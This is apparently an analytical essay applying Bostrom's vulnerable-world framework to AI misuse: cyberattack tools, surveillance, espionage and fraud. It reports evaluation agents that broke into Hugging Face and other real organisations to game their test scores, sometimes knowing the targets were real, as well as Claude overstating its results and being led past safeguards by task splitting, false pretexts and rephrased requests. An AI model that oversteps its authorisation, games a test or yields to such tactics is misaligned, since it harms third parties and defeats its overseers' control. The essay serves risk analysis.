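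ARTEX's developer withdrew it in October 2026, but copies and a commercial version continued to spread. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet and believed the true number was significantly higher, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026). These panels do not necessarily all belong to criminals, because ARTEX was designed for testers whom companies pay to break into their systems. Whether its use is legitimate depends on whether the target's owner agreed.

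### Willingness rises as the harm falls

In the earlier formula, $E = N \times r \times q \times D$, the willing share $r$ was Bostrom's figure of one in a million for mass murder. Bostrom notes in a footnote that malicious hackers already show many of the motives he expects in people who would use an easy nuclear weapon, and that some have cut off cities' vital services to extort money. But he thinks the group willing to use nuclear weapons is surely much smaller than the group willing to hack, because hacking is much less destructive, which means that $r$ depends on $D$.

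One simple way to write this, which is not Bostrom's, fixes $r$ at one in a million for an act that kills 150,000 people and lets it rise as the death toll falls:

$$r(D) = 10^{-6} \times \left(\frac{150{,}000}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly people become willing to attack as the damage $D$ falls. Total harm is proportional to $r \times D$, so it varies as $D^{1-\alpha}$. Rare, severe acts cause most of the harm if $\alpha$ is below 1, and common, milder acts cause most of it if $\alpha$ is above 1. The table assumes that a million people are able to attack and that each willing person succeeds once.

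| Deaths per attack | Willing people if α = 0.5 | Total deaths | Willing people if α = 1 | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 1 | 150,000 | 1 | 150,000 |
| 1,500 | 10 | 15,000 | 100 | 150,000 |
| 15 | 100 | 1,500 | 10,000 | 150,000 |

For the milder acts to cause as much expected harm as the more destructive ones, one person in a hundred would have to be willing to kill fifteen people, which is hard to believe. For killing, $\alpha$ is probably well below 1, and a higher $r$ does not offset a lower $D$.

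Cybercrime differs because the harm is mostly financial and the attacker makes money. Theft attracts people who would never hurt anybody, so $r$ probably jumps at the point where an act becomes profitable and bloodless. The earlier formula also assumed that each willing person makes one attempt. A bomber may get only one, but an extortionist can go on for years, and an AI agent can work on several victims at once. So the formula needs another term, $a$, for the number of attempts per attacker:

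$$E = N \times r(D) \times a \times q \times D$$

AI raises $N$, $a$ and $q$ together in cybercrime, and $r$ is already high. Only $D$ is small.

### Whether many attacks could add up

Theft and extortion could plausibly reach only one of Bostrom's two thresholds for devastation, the halving of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the loss would have to be about $60 trillion a year. If each successful attack destroyed $5 million of output, about ten times the larger demands in the 2025 campaign, reaching the threshold would take 12 million successes a year. If 100 million people were able to attack and one in a thousand did, those 100,000 attackers would need an average of 120 successes each per year.

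That rate is not absurd, since the criminal in the 2025 case hit at least 17 organisations, apparently within about a month, which would be some 200 a year. The $5 million is the weaker assumption. Ransoms move money without destroying output, and when a company stops trading, its competitors pick up some of the sales. There are also not 12 million organisations with $5 million to lose every year. Above all, extortionists need victims who can pay, so the motive that makes $r$ large would weaken as the economy shrank.

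A disaster of this kind would be closer to Bostrom's Type-2b than to Type-1, because it would come from many people with the ordinary motive of getting rich.

The sum also treats attacks as separate events, but many organisations depend on the same few suppliers, which makes the worst case far worse even if the expected damage is the same. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious outage each year. If the outages are independent, about ten companies have one each year, and the chance that half of them fail together is almost zero. If all 1,000 rely on one provider with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the average is still ten outages a year, but about once a century all the companies fail at the same time.

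Recent break-ins followed this pattern. Besides the breach at the software provider, which affected about 200 customers, hackers in November 2026 used a flaw in a website-optimisation service to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations, including CNN and Equifax (Stanton, *What is ARTEX?*, 2026). ARTEX users who had compromised a cloud-backup service tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. But businesses keep running after their data is stolen, and none of these incidents came close to stopping an economy.

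In the same month, Microsoft 365 had an outage, flights across the United States were halted, and several large banks had problems. Stanton found no evidence tying these incidents to ARTEX, and officials had not attributed any of them to a cyberattack. They still show that many people can lose a shared service at once, but the halt to flights lasted hours, far short of the decade that Bostrom's threshold requires. An organisation with good backups can restore its software faster than a city can be rebuilt after a bombing.

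Recovery can also fail. The hacktivist in Anthropic's 2026 cases tampered with a victim's backups, so restoring them would have let the intruder back in. Victims share the specialists who investigate and repair break-ins, and Legal 500 warns that in a surge of attacks some organisations may be unable to get their help quickly. The worst case would be a simultaneous attack on services that repair work depends on, such as electricity and telecommunications. A long outage of those services could also kill people.

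Defenders have advantages that potential victims of a nuclear or biological attack would lack. They can use the same AI as attackers to find a flaw and patch it before anybody uses it. AISI says that defenders have already reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. The 4 to 7 months before open-weight models catch up therefore give defenders a head start, provided that they get access to the best closed models and act on what they learn. Haigh advised fixing vulnerabilities within hours, taking unpatchable old systems offline, and keeping tested backups, though he acknowledged that none of this was new. In December 2026 the FBI began a 90-day campaign through all 55 of its field offices to help companies defend themselves (Constantin, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*, 2026).

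Such a campaign is needed because a patch protects only those who install it. Large technology companies can keep up with AI-assisted attackers by using AI themselves, but a small hospital with one technician may not be able to. This gap makes a steady rise in theft and disruption likely, but it adds much less to the risk of devastation, because most poorly defended organisations are not ones that everybody else depends on.

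Someone in the apocalyptic residual could also use these tools, and would not care whether victims could pay. Crippling a continent's power supply would be highly destructive, so the share of people willing to attempt it would fall back towards one in a million. Among 100 million capable people, that still leaves about 100. Whether they would create a Type-1 vulnerability depends on whether $q$ is appreciable against the best-defended systems and whether the damage would outlast the repairs. The public tests do not yet measure either. AISI's hardest network had no defenders, and the models' task was to gain control of it, not to keep it broken for ten years.

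## AI agents that attacked a company without a malicious user

All the break-ins described so far were either simulated or started by someone who wanted them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, although nobody had asked them to. This case is hard to classify by intent. It also raises the question of whether AI only makes other weapons easier to use, or could itself become an easy-destruction technology.

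### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do, so it applied fewer safeguards than in its public products. It intended the agents to work separately, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

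Most of the agents involved had tasks they could not do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from that set. The agents soon found a way to work out the flags without exploiting anything. But they inferred from the test's published description that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

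Hugging Face's investigators saw the motive a little differently, believing that the agents expected the platform to hold the test's solutions and went looking for them, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR had better evidence because it could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, in about 1,300 transcripts. But its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In both accounts, the agents were trying to score better on the test, and the harm to Hugging Face was a by-product.

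The agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained internal passwords and keys. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to this test or a similar one.

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another stopped because of the same doubt, then took a message from another agent as permission to proceed. A few refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

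### Whether it was misuse

Under Anderljung and Hazell's definition, the attack was not misuse, because nobody used the agents to achieve a harmful outcome. Bengio and colleagues would call it a malfunction. It also fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's accident category, since the systems behaved in ways their makers did not intend. It is an unusual accident, though, because many of these agents read their situation correctly, unlike the self-driving car in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, which misreads the road. AI researchers usually call this misalignment, meaning that a system pursues something other than what its developers want. OpenAI also uses that word, and describes the attack as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

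Yet people at OpenAI had told each agent to break into something, and the agents chose a different victim. The intent test therefore depends on how precisely we describe what the person wanted. Suppose a user tells an agent to make as much money as it can by any means, and it robs a bank's customers. The user did not ask for a robbery but could easily have foreseen one, which is closer to recklessness than to accident on the legal scale described earlier.

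OpenAI's own conduct may also fall between misuse and pure accident. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that inadequate testing and safeguards had allowed the attack. According to IBTimes UK, he claims in the complaint that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, but does not claim that it wanted anybody hacked. OpenAI concedes that one of its teams noticed warning signs in late May and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Krueger had this kind of case in mind when he objected that "accident" lets developers off too lightly.

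### Similar breaches in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up meant they were online.

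In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had noted in its written reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

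Anthropic considers these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around a model during a test) than to an alignment failure. That seems fair for the unreleased model but less so for Opus 4.7, which had correctly identified a real victim. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

Later disclosures complicate the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet while the institute was testing it. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a mistaken belief that it was offline is unlikely to explain this incident. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*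 (2026) disclosed a fourth breach, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed in January and the first review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

None of these incidents was misuse either. Claude was mostly wrong about the facts, while many of OpenAI's agents had the facts right and went ahead anyway. This difference matters for judging the models' training, but it wouldn't affect Bostrom's test, which depends on how much damage such events can do and how often they will occur.

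### An attack with no willing attacker

For mass murder, Bostrom put $r$, the share of capable people who are willing to do it, at about one in a million. For agents that attack without instructions, the equivalent is the share of runs that turn into attacks. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that attacked were between 1 and 7 per cent of them.

The 2 per cent rate comes from close to the worst conditions: impossible tasks, an instruction to hack and weak safeguards. The agents also influenced one another, so the rate doesn't reflect 700 independent decisions. OpenAI later found that, in the same test, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. A hundredth of 2 per cent is one in 5,000, which is still 200 times Bostrom's figure.

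The comparison is loose, because breaking into a server does far less harm than killing a city's population, and there is no evidence that these agents would have done anything lethal to get a better score. But developers run agents in very large numbers, so even a rare tendency to break into servers will produce incidents without a human attacker.

Bostrom's Type-0, the limiting case of Type-1, covers disasters that need no malicious user. In these cases, normally responsible people go ahead with a technology after an ordinary amount of scrutiny, so $K$, the number of willing attackers that devastation requires, is zero. Neither shrinking the apocalyptic residual nor screening users would reduce this risk.

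Like a Type-0 vulnerability, the Hugging Face attack had no ill-intentioned person behind it, but it was far too small to be one. A larger version would be Type-0 if developers had honestly misjudged the danger, and Type-2a if they had gone ahead because they feared a rival. OpenAI slowed down after the attack, pausing some training and holding back its largest planned run.

### Where Bostrom's paper places AI

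Bostrom's examples of Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which destruction becomes easy, are nuclear and biological and do not include AI. He does name AI, along with biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones, as a technology that might some day offer states a safe first strike. In a footnote he adds that AI is among the advances already threatening to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals. The race to build superintelligence, mentioned earlier, is also a Type-2a danger. In all of these AI cases, the danger comes from a few powerful actors with fairly ordinary motives.

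The paper also describes AI as a defence against Type-1 vulnerabilities. In a scenario Bostrom calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can send the police. Bostrom estimates that, at $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. He also notes that an AI police force could help a regime murder its own people.

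His definition of Type-1 doesn't exclude AI. He was writing in 2019, when no AI system could carry out a complex attack by itself, so his silence on AI as a Type-1 technology is weak evidence about whether the systems of 2026 qualify.

### Whether AI could be the weapon

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats AI, including superintelligence, as an enabling technology. It calls AI an amplifier of terrorist capabilities and warns that AI hackers and virologists would lower the barriers to catastrophe. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and considers it more than a new weapon because it would speed up all future military innovation. This corresponds to drawing balls faster from Bostrom's urn of possible inventions.

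A chemical attack succeeds only if the attacker completes several steps, each of which takes skill or materials. If an AI agent can do every step, AI could itself be the destructive technology, because the user's skill no longer matters and the number of empowered actors, $N$, becomes the number of people with access to the agent. Few of them would want to request an attack, but if one in a million of 100 million users did, there would be 100 requests.

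A lone extremist with a few hundred agents of this kind would also not need to recruit accomplices. Kallenborn and Ackerman thought apocalyptic groups would be rare because nearly every member would have to share the motive. At Hugging Face, the agents divided the work among themselves, and one of them issued a large share of the assignments. METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone.

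The attack is good evidence that AI can manage a long operation without human direction, but weaker evidence that it can do so against a target a user has chosen. OpenAI's agents could go wherever they found a weakness, and Anthropic's unreleased model looked at about 9,000 targets to get into one. A thief can accept any victim, but someone who wants to devastate a civilization has to defeat particular systems, which are usually better defended.

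Physical materials are a further obstacle. However clever it is, an agent on a computer cannot enrich uranium or grow a virus without people or machines to do the work. Even small practical requirements hindered Mythos 5. It needed an email address to publish its package, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to pay for a phone number and failed, but then found an email service that did not require one.

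For biological and chemical weapons, this objection limits AI to an enabling role for now. It applies much less to purely digital attacks. Bostrom points out that restricting materials is useless when the ingredients are already everywhere, as computers are. The closest equivalent to plutonium may be the specialised chips that run many agents at once. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track these chips much as they track fissile material, and developers to guard model weights against theft.

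Running the best models on their developers' computers seems to reduce the risk, because a developer can refuse a request and close the account. Bostrom recommends a similar arrangement for DNA synthesis, with a few closely monitored providers instead of machines that anybody can buy. OpenAI says the review system it uses for its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions, and Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its own cases. But hosting protects only against customers, and in July the danger came from inside the developer. The protection also ends once comparable models are open to everyone. OpenAI expects that soon and says others may then use such abilities deliberately.

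Defenders will also have powerful AI, but its safeguards can hinder them. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki that safeguards in closed models stopped the models from analysing the attack, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The company turned to an open model that it could adapt and run itself. For a while, the attacking agents had fewer restrictions than the people investigating them. Of the organisations that Claude broke into, the two that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

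Wolf's experience is a reason to give defenders better access, and it complicates the case for blanket restrictions. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, goes further in Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). He puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at close to zero and defends open models as part of the answer to AI's risks. His business is built on sharing models, and his figure is a personal estimate. Still, his company survived an AI attack with little lasting damage.

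### What would count as evidence

In the uplift formula introduced earlier, a user's effective capability depends on both the AI and what the user can do unaided, $C_{\text{user}}$. Skilled users should get much more dangerous results than unskilled ones if AI is only an enabling technology, but $C_{\text{user}}$ should hardly matter if AI has become the weapon. Researchers could test which is the case by giving professionals and complete beginners the same agent and the same simulated target, then comparing their success rates.

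Equal success would not be enough, because a harmless tool can be equally easy for everyone to use. The tests would also have to show large and lasting damage, for example by asking agents to keep a simulated power grid down while skilled people try to restore it. People no developer supervises would also have to be able to get this ability at a price an individual could pay. An agent that needed a state's supply of chips would be dangerous but closer to Type-2a.

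A fair test for biology would repeat Hong and colleagues' laboratory tasks, with the same harmless virus, but have an agent direct automated equipment while an untrained person only makes the request. Success would be much stronger evidence of change than a higher score on written questions. No published test has gone that far, although in ABC-Bench a robot did assemble DNA by running scripts that a model had written.

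The change is further along in cyberattacks. Agents have solved AISI's hardest simulated network when given a single objective, and agents have broken into Hugging Face, a real company that nobody had told them to attack. Neither case involved a long shutdown of a service that many people depend on.

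## Misuse by states and companies

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, but in other cases a government or company did want what the AI did, and it had staff, money and often legal authority. Bostrom's Type-1 category concerns people who are normally too weak to do mass harm and suddenly gain the means. Governments already have armies and police, so their abuses fall outside it. The definitions of misuse have no such limit and cover a minister who misuses an AI system as well as a poisoner who does.

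### A spying campaign that AI mostly carried out

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

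The operators chose a target, and their software split the attack into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude, each of which looked legitimate by itself. The operators told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, wrote code to exploit the weaknesses it found, tried stolen passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People approved the main steps, such as launching an exploit or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes.

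Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If human effort is what limits a spying agency, a team of fixed size whose AI does a share $s$ of the work can take on at most this many times as much:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

The gain is fivefold at 80 per cent and tenfold at 90 per cent. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check everything.

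China rejected the accusation, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported doubts about how autonomous the operation had been. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that experts thought Anthropic had played down the human role and that some researchers suspected the claims were marketing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its product looking powerful, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs.

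Still, TechRadar accepted that AI probably did 80 to 90 per cent of the attack, so the dispute is mostly about whether the remaining 10 to 20 per cent was decisive. People picked the targets and gave the approvals, and the campaign would not have happened without them. The attribution is less certain. Anthropic's 2026 survey of misuse calls the group "suspected state-sponsored", which is more cautious than the company's wording the year before.

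According to that survey, the method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One was a Russian-speaking operator whose targets and techniques Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The operator went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected.

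Whether this kind of spying is misuse depends on who is spying. Anderljung and Hazell's definition requires a harmful outcome, but the agency responsible would say it was protecting its country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would ask whether the use was unethical, and few governments think their own spying is unethical. Stealing from private companies under false pretences seems to be misuse under all these definitions. But if a Ukrainian agency used the same method, with the same uplift from AI, to read Russian military mail, many people who condemn GTG-1002 would approve.

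### Surveillance with fewer people

Governments have also used Claude to watch their own citizens. The best-documented case is in Mali, where Anthropic found that one person, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, had relied mainly on Claude to engineer a national interception system. The system, Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings, and write an intelligence dossier on any phone number on request.

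Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the consultant designed the system to get around that requirement. Users can generate dossiers without being asked for legal authority. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Mali's security services detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban did not affect the system, which runs on the government's own computers with other models.

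In China, a municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A user with links to a police academy asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but the user rephrased the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Two Iranian units built tools for a shared case-management system in which each person's file lists their beliefs and criminal record and has a tab marked "action". One of the units claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year.

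All this is Anthropic's own account of its customers, and the company can see what they typed more clearly than what happened afterwards. One part of the account has outside support, because a commercial surveillance product that Anthropic found a vendor building in 2026 closely matches one that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023 from leaked Colombian military files.

AI mostly saved labour. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). Anthropic says one Chinese office that monitors religious groups used to need many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. If an analyst could finish one investigation per working day, or about 20 a month,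 2,000 a month would take 100 analysts. None of these cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, so withholding those models would not have prevented them.

The Chinese policing is misuse under all the definitions, since the police meant to do something to those ten citizens that most outsiders would call harm. The Malian consultant is harder to classify because he or she may have cared only about the fee. A definition that requires harmful intent might therefore cover the client but not the consultant, unless building a system to evade the courts is itself evidence of intent.

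### A company's database of faces

Clearview AI, an American company, copied images of people from websites and social media into a database that its customers search with facial recognition. In 2021 the company claimed to hold more than 3 billion images, and Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* gives a later figure of more than 10 billion faces. It also describes complaints that Privacy International and allied groups filed in 2021 with regulators in Britain, France, Italy, Greece and Austria.

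Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 for collecting images of British residents. Clearview appealed, and in 2023 a tribunal overturned the fine because it found that the activity fell outside British data protection law. ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that a higher tribunal reversed this decision in October 2025. Clearview had argued that the law did not apply to it because it served foreign police forces and government agencies. The higher tribunal disagreed because it found that the company's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of British residents.

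In that judgment, the tribunal decided who may regulate Clearview and sent the question of whether the company broke the rules back to the lower tribunal. In December 2025 it gave Clearview permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal over who may regulate it. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), a law firm's note from March, still described the company as having permission to appeal.

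Regulators in France, Hamburg, the Netherlands, Italy and Austria had also decided that the equivalent European law covered Clearview, according to Clifford Chance's *The reach of GDPR and the breadth of behavioural monitoring* (2025). France imposed a second penalty when the company did not comply with its order. Penalties may achieve little, though. Fines are practically unenforceable against a firm with no assets in Britain, according to URM Consulting's *ICO’s Appeal in Clearview AI Case Upheld*, which mentions criminal proceedings as another possible route.

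Clearview sold a search service for profit, and the British case does not depend on the company wishing to harm anyone in the photographs. Anderljung and Hazell's definition therefore probably excludes Clearview's conduct, as does Bengio and colleagues'. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wider definition could include it, because taking billions of people's faces without asking them may well be unethical, even when the buyer is a detective investigating a murder. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe also list the erosion of privacy among their structural harms, because AI makes data easier to collect and sell, which can hurt society even if nobody obviously misuses the technology. On that view, a rival would probably have built the database if Clearview had not.

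Regulators avoided the question of motive. Under data protection law, they assess what a company did with people's information and whether it was entitled to do so. Both are easier to establish than what its managers wanted.

### Powerful actors in Bostrom's scheme

None of these cases is a Type-1 vulnerability. The actors were few and had the ordinary motives of security, power and profit. The cases look more like Type-2a, but nothing the spies or the police did came close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

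Espionage could still contribute indirectly to a Type-2a disaster. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a "cybersecurity dilemma", in which states feel pressure to break into one another's networks first and to escalate quickly in a crisis. A government that finds an intruder in the computers that run its power grid or its missiles may not be able to tell whether the intruder came to spy or to attack. If AI lets a rival attempt five or ten times as many intrusions, that government will have to make that judgment more often.

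The closest fit for repression is a footnote in which Bostrom describes a special case of Type-2a, where several regimes could together reach the threshold by harming their own populations. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that some leaders would kill a large part of their people to keep power or gain resources. At present this would usually backfire by provoking revolts and wrecking the economy. Both restraints would disappear if a centralized AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could replace the workers.

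But he also argues that a ruler with such a police force would already be secure without mass killing, and that an automated economy could keep everybody comfortable on a small share of its income. This is reassuring about rulers who want only power and wealth, but less so about those who kill for ideology or ethnic hatred, as several did in the twentieth century.

The high threshold is also why he speaks of several regimes. If every SIM card in Mali belonged to a different person and the government killed them all, the toll would be about 25 million, or 2 per cent of the 1.2 billion deaths required. Regimes that ruled 4 billion people between them would have to kill 30 per cent of them. A dictatorship that imprisons thousands and frightens millions does not meet the threshold, however long it lasts.

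Bostrom mentions another version of his hypothesis that replaces devastation with existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent blighting of humanity's future as well as extinction. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove might qualify even if it killed few people. Neither version covers Clearview or most corporate misuse.

### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need and let a very small group seize power, or let an elected leader keep it illegally. They describe three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government then adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to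 the strongest AI capabilities in areas such as weapons design, strategy and cyberattack.

The plotters would be a small group, but this is not Type-1, because the danger comes from an ability that only a few people have, and wanting power is a common motive.

A ruler who dismisses staff lowers the chance that someone will refuse to join a plot or leak it, and the earlier formula for at least one success in many attempts gives an estimate of the effect. If each member has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or leaking, and they decide independently, a plot that needs 100 people has an 87 per cent chance of a leak or refusal, and one that needs five has about a 10 per cent chance. Large numbers of people therefore make a conspiracy fragile, although they make an easy weapon more dangerous because only one person needs to use it. The protection is weaker in practice than the formula implies, because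 conspirators choose one another for loyalty and watch what the others do, so their decisions are not independent.

The surveillance cases support only part of the argument. AI replaced programmers in Mali and analysts in China, any of whom might have leaked, but it has not replaced the people who make arrests. A coup also needs people to hold buildings and face crowds, and soldiers can refuse to do this until machines can do it instead. Opponents and rival institutions will also have AI, unless the plotters control all of it.

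AI systems might refuse, as human officials sometimes do. Claude turned down several requests from the Chinese and Iranian users, including ones for covert interrogation and explicit profiling. But it reversed one refusal after a second prompt, and it did much of the software work when users broke it into harmless-looking pieces. A regime can also run an open model on its own machines, as Mali did. Klein told Axios that he had seen users move to open models when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble.

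### When the remedy is surveillance

Bostrom's main remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is preventive policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt at mass destruction. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, stopping nine attempts in ten is not enough. A state would have to watch everybody, and the same surveillance would show it who attends opposition meetings.

It would also have to act on weak evidence. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. At his estimate of one willing attacker per million people, the world has 8,000 plotters, so this policy would imprison 800,000 innocent people. A system that wrongly accused just one person in 10,000 would produce the same result. In a repressive state, officials could choose those people for their politics, and nobody outside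 could tell them from people accused by mistake.

Bostrom concedes that surveillance could help protect despots from rebellion, and he calls building such a system in advance "turnkey totalitarianism" because someone could later use it for repression. He still considers building one early and leaving it mostly unused, because a dangerous recipe could appear online with hours or days of warning, while a working system would take years to build. Starting carefully in calm times might also prevent a harsher system from being built in a panic. He does not claim that these considerations settle the matter.

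Suppose the chance of a Type-1 disaster is 0.1 per cent a year and the system would prevent nine in ten such disasters, removing 0.09 percentage points of risk, but would add 0.2 points to the yearly chance of a lasting tyranny. Building it would then be worthwhile only if the tyranny would be less than 45 per cent as bad as the disaster. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The case for the system weakens if the tyranny would be permanent, because humanity might recover from losing 15 per cent of its people.

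Bostrom hopes that good design could reduce the risk of abuse. Under what he calls structured transparency, the system would work only with the permission of several independent bodies, and officials would see only the information they needed. He also imagines sending anonymised footage to 100 random citizens, who would vote on whether the police should see it. These ideas are sensible where courts can enforce them. In Mali, the law already required an independent body's permission, but one consultant with an AI subscription designed a system that left out this step.

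## Fraud, fake images and persuasion

AI surveillance takes a government or a company to run, but one person with an AI subscription can defraud a stranger. Fraud is misuse under every definition discussed so far, because the criminal intends to take somebody's money. Fraud, fake sexual images and AI propaganda all rank very low on Bostrom's test.

### Losses to AI-assisted fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has collected reports of online crime from the public since 2000, and 2025 is the first year for which it counted complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in total, with losses of $20.877 billion, so those mentioning AI made up about 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses.

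The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $21,000 in all complaints. This doesn't show that AI doubles what a fraudster can steal, because about $632 million of the AI-linked losses came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams are the costliest kind of online crime with or without AI, and the FBI puts total losses from them at $8.6 billion for 2025.

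The FBI said its AI figures could be too low. A victim who spent weeks chatting with a machine may believe it was a person and not mention AI. Some victims may also blame AI for a scam that a person wrote. In either case, the $893 million measures losses where AI was present, which is different from uplift because many of the same criminals would have stolen something without AI.

### Sexual images of children

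The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), Europe's largest hotline for online child sexual abuse material (CSAM), identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025. That was 14 per cent more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Fortune's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* reported that videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, reported that about 65 per cent of the AI videos were in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43 per cent of other videos.

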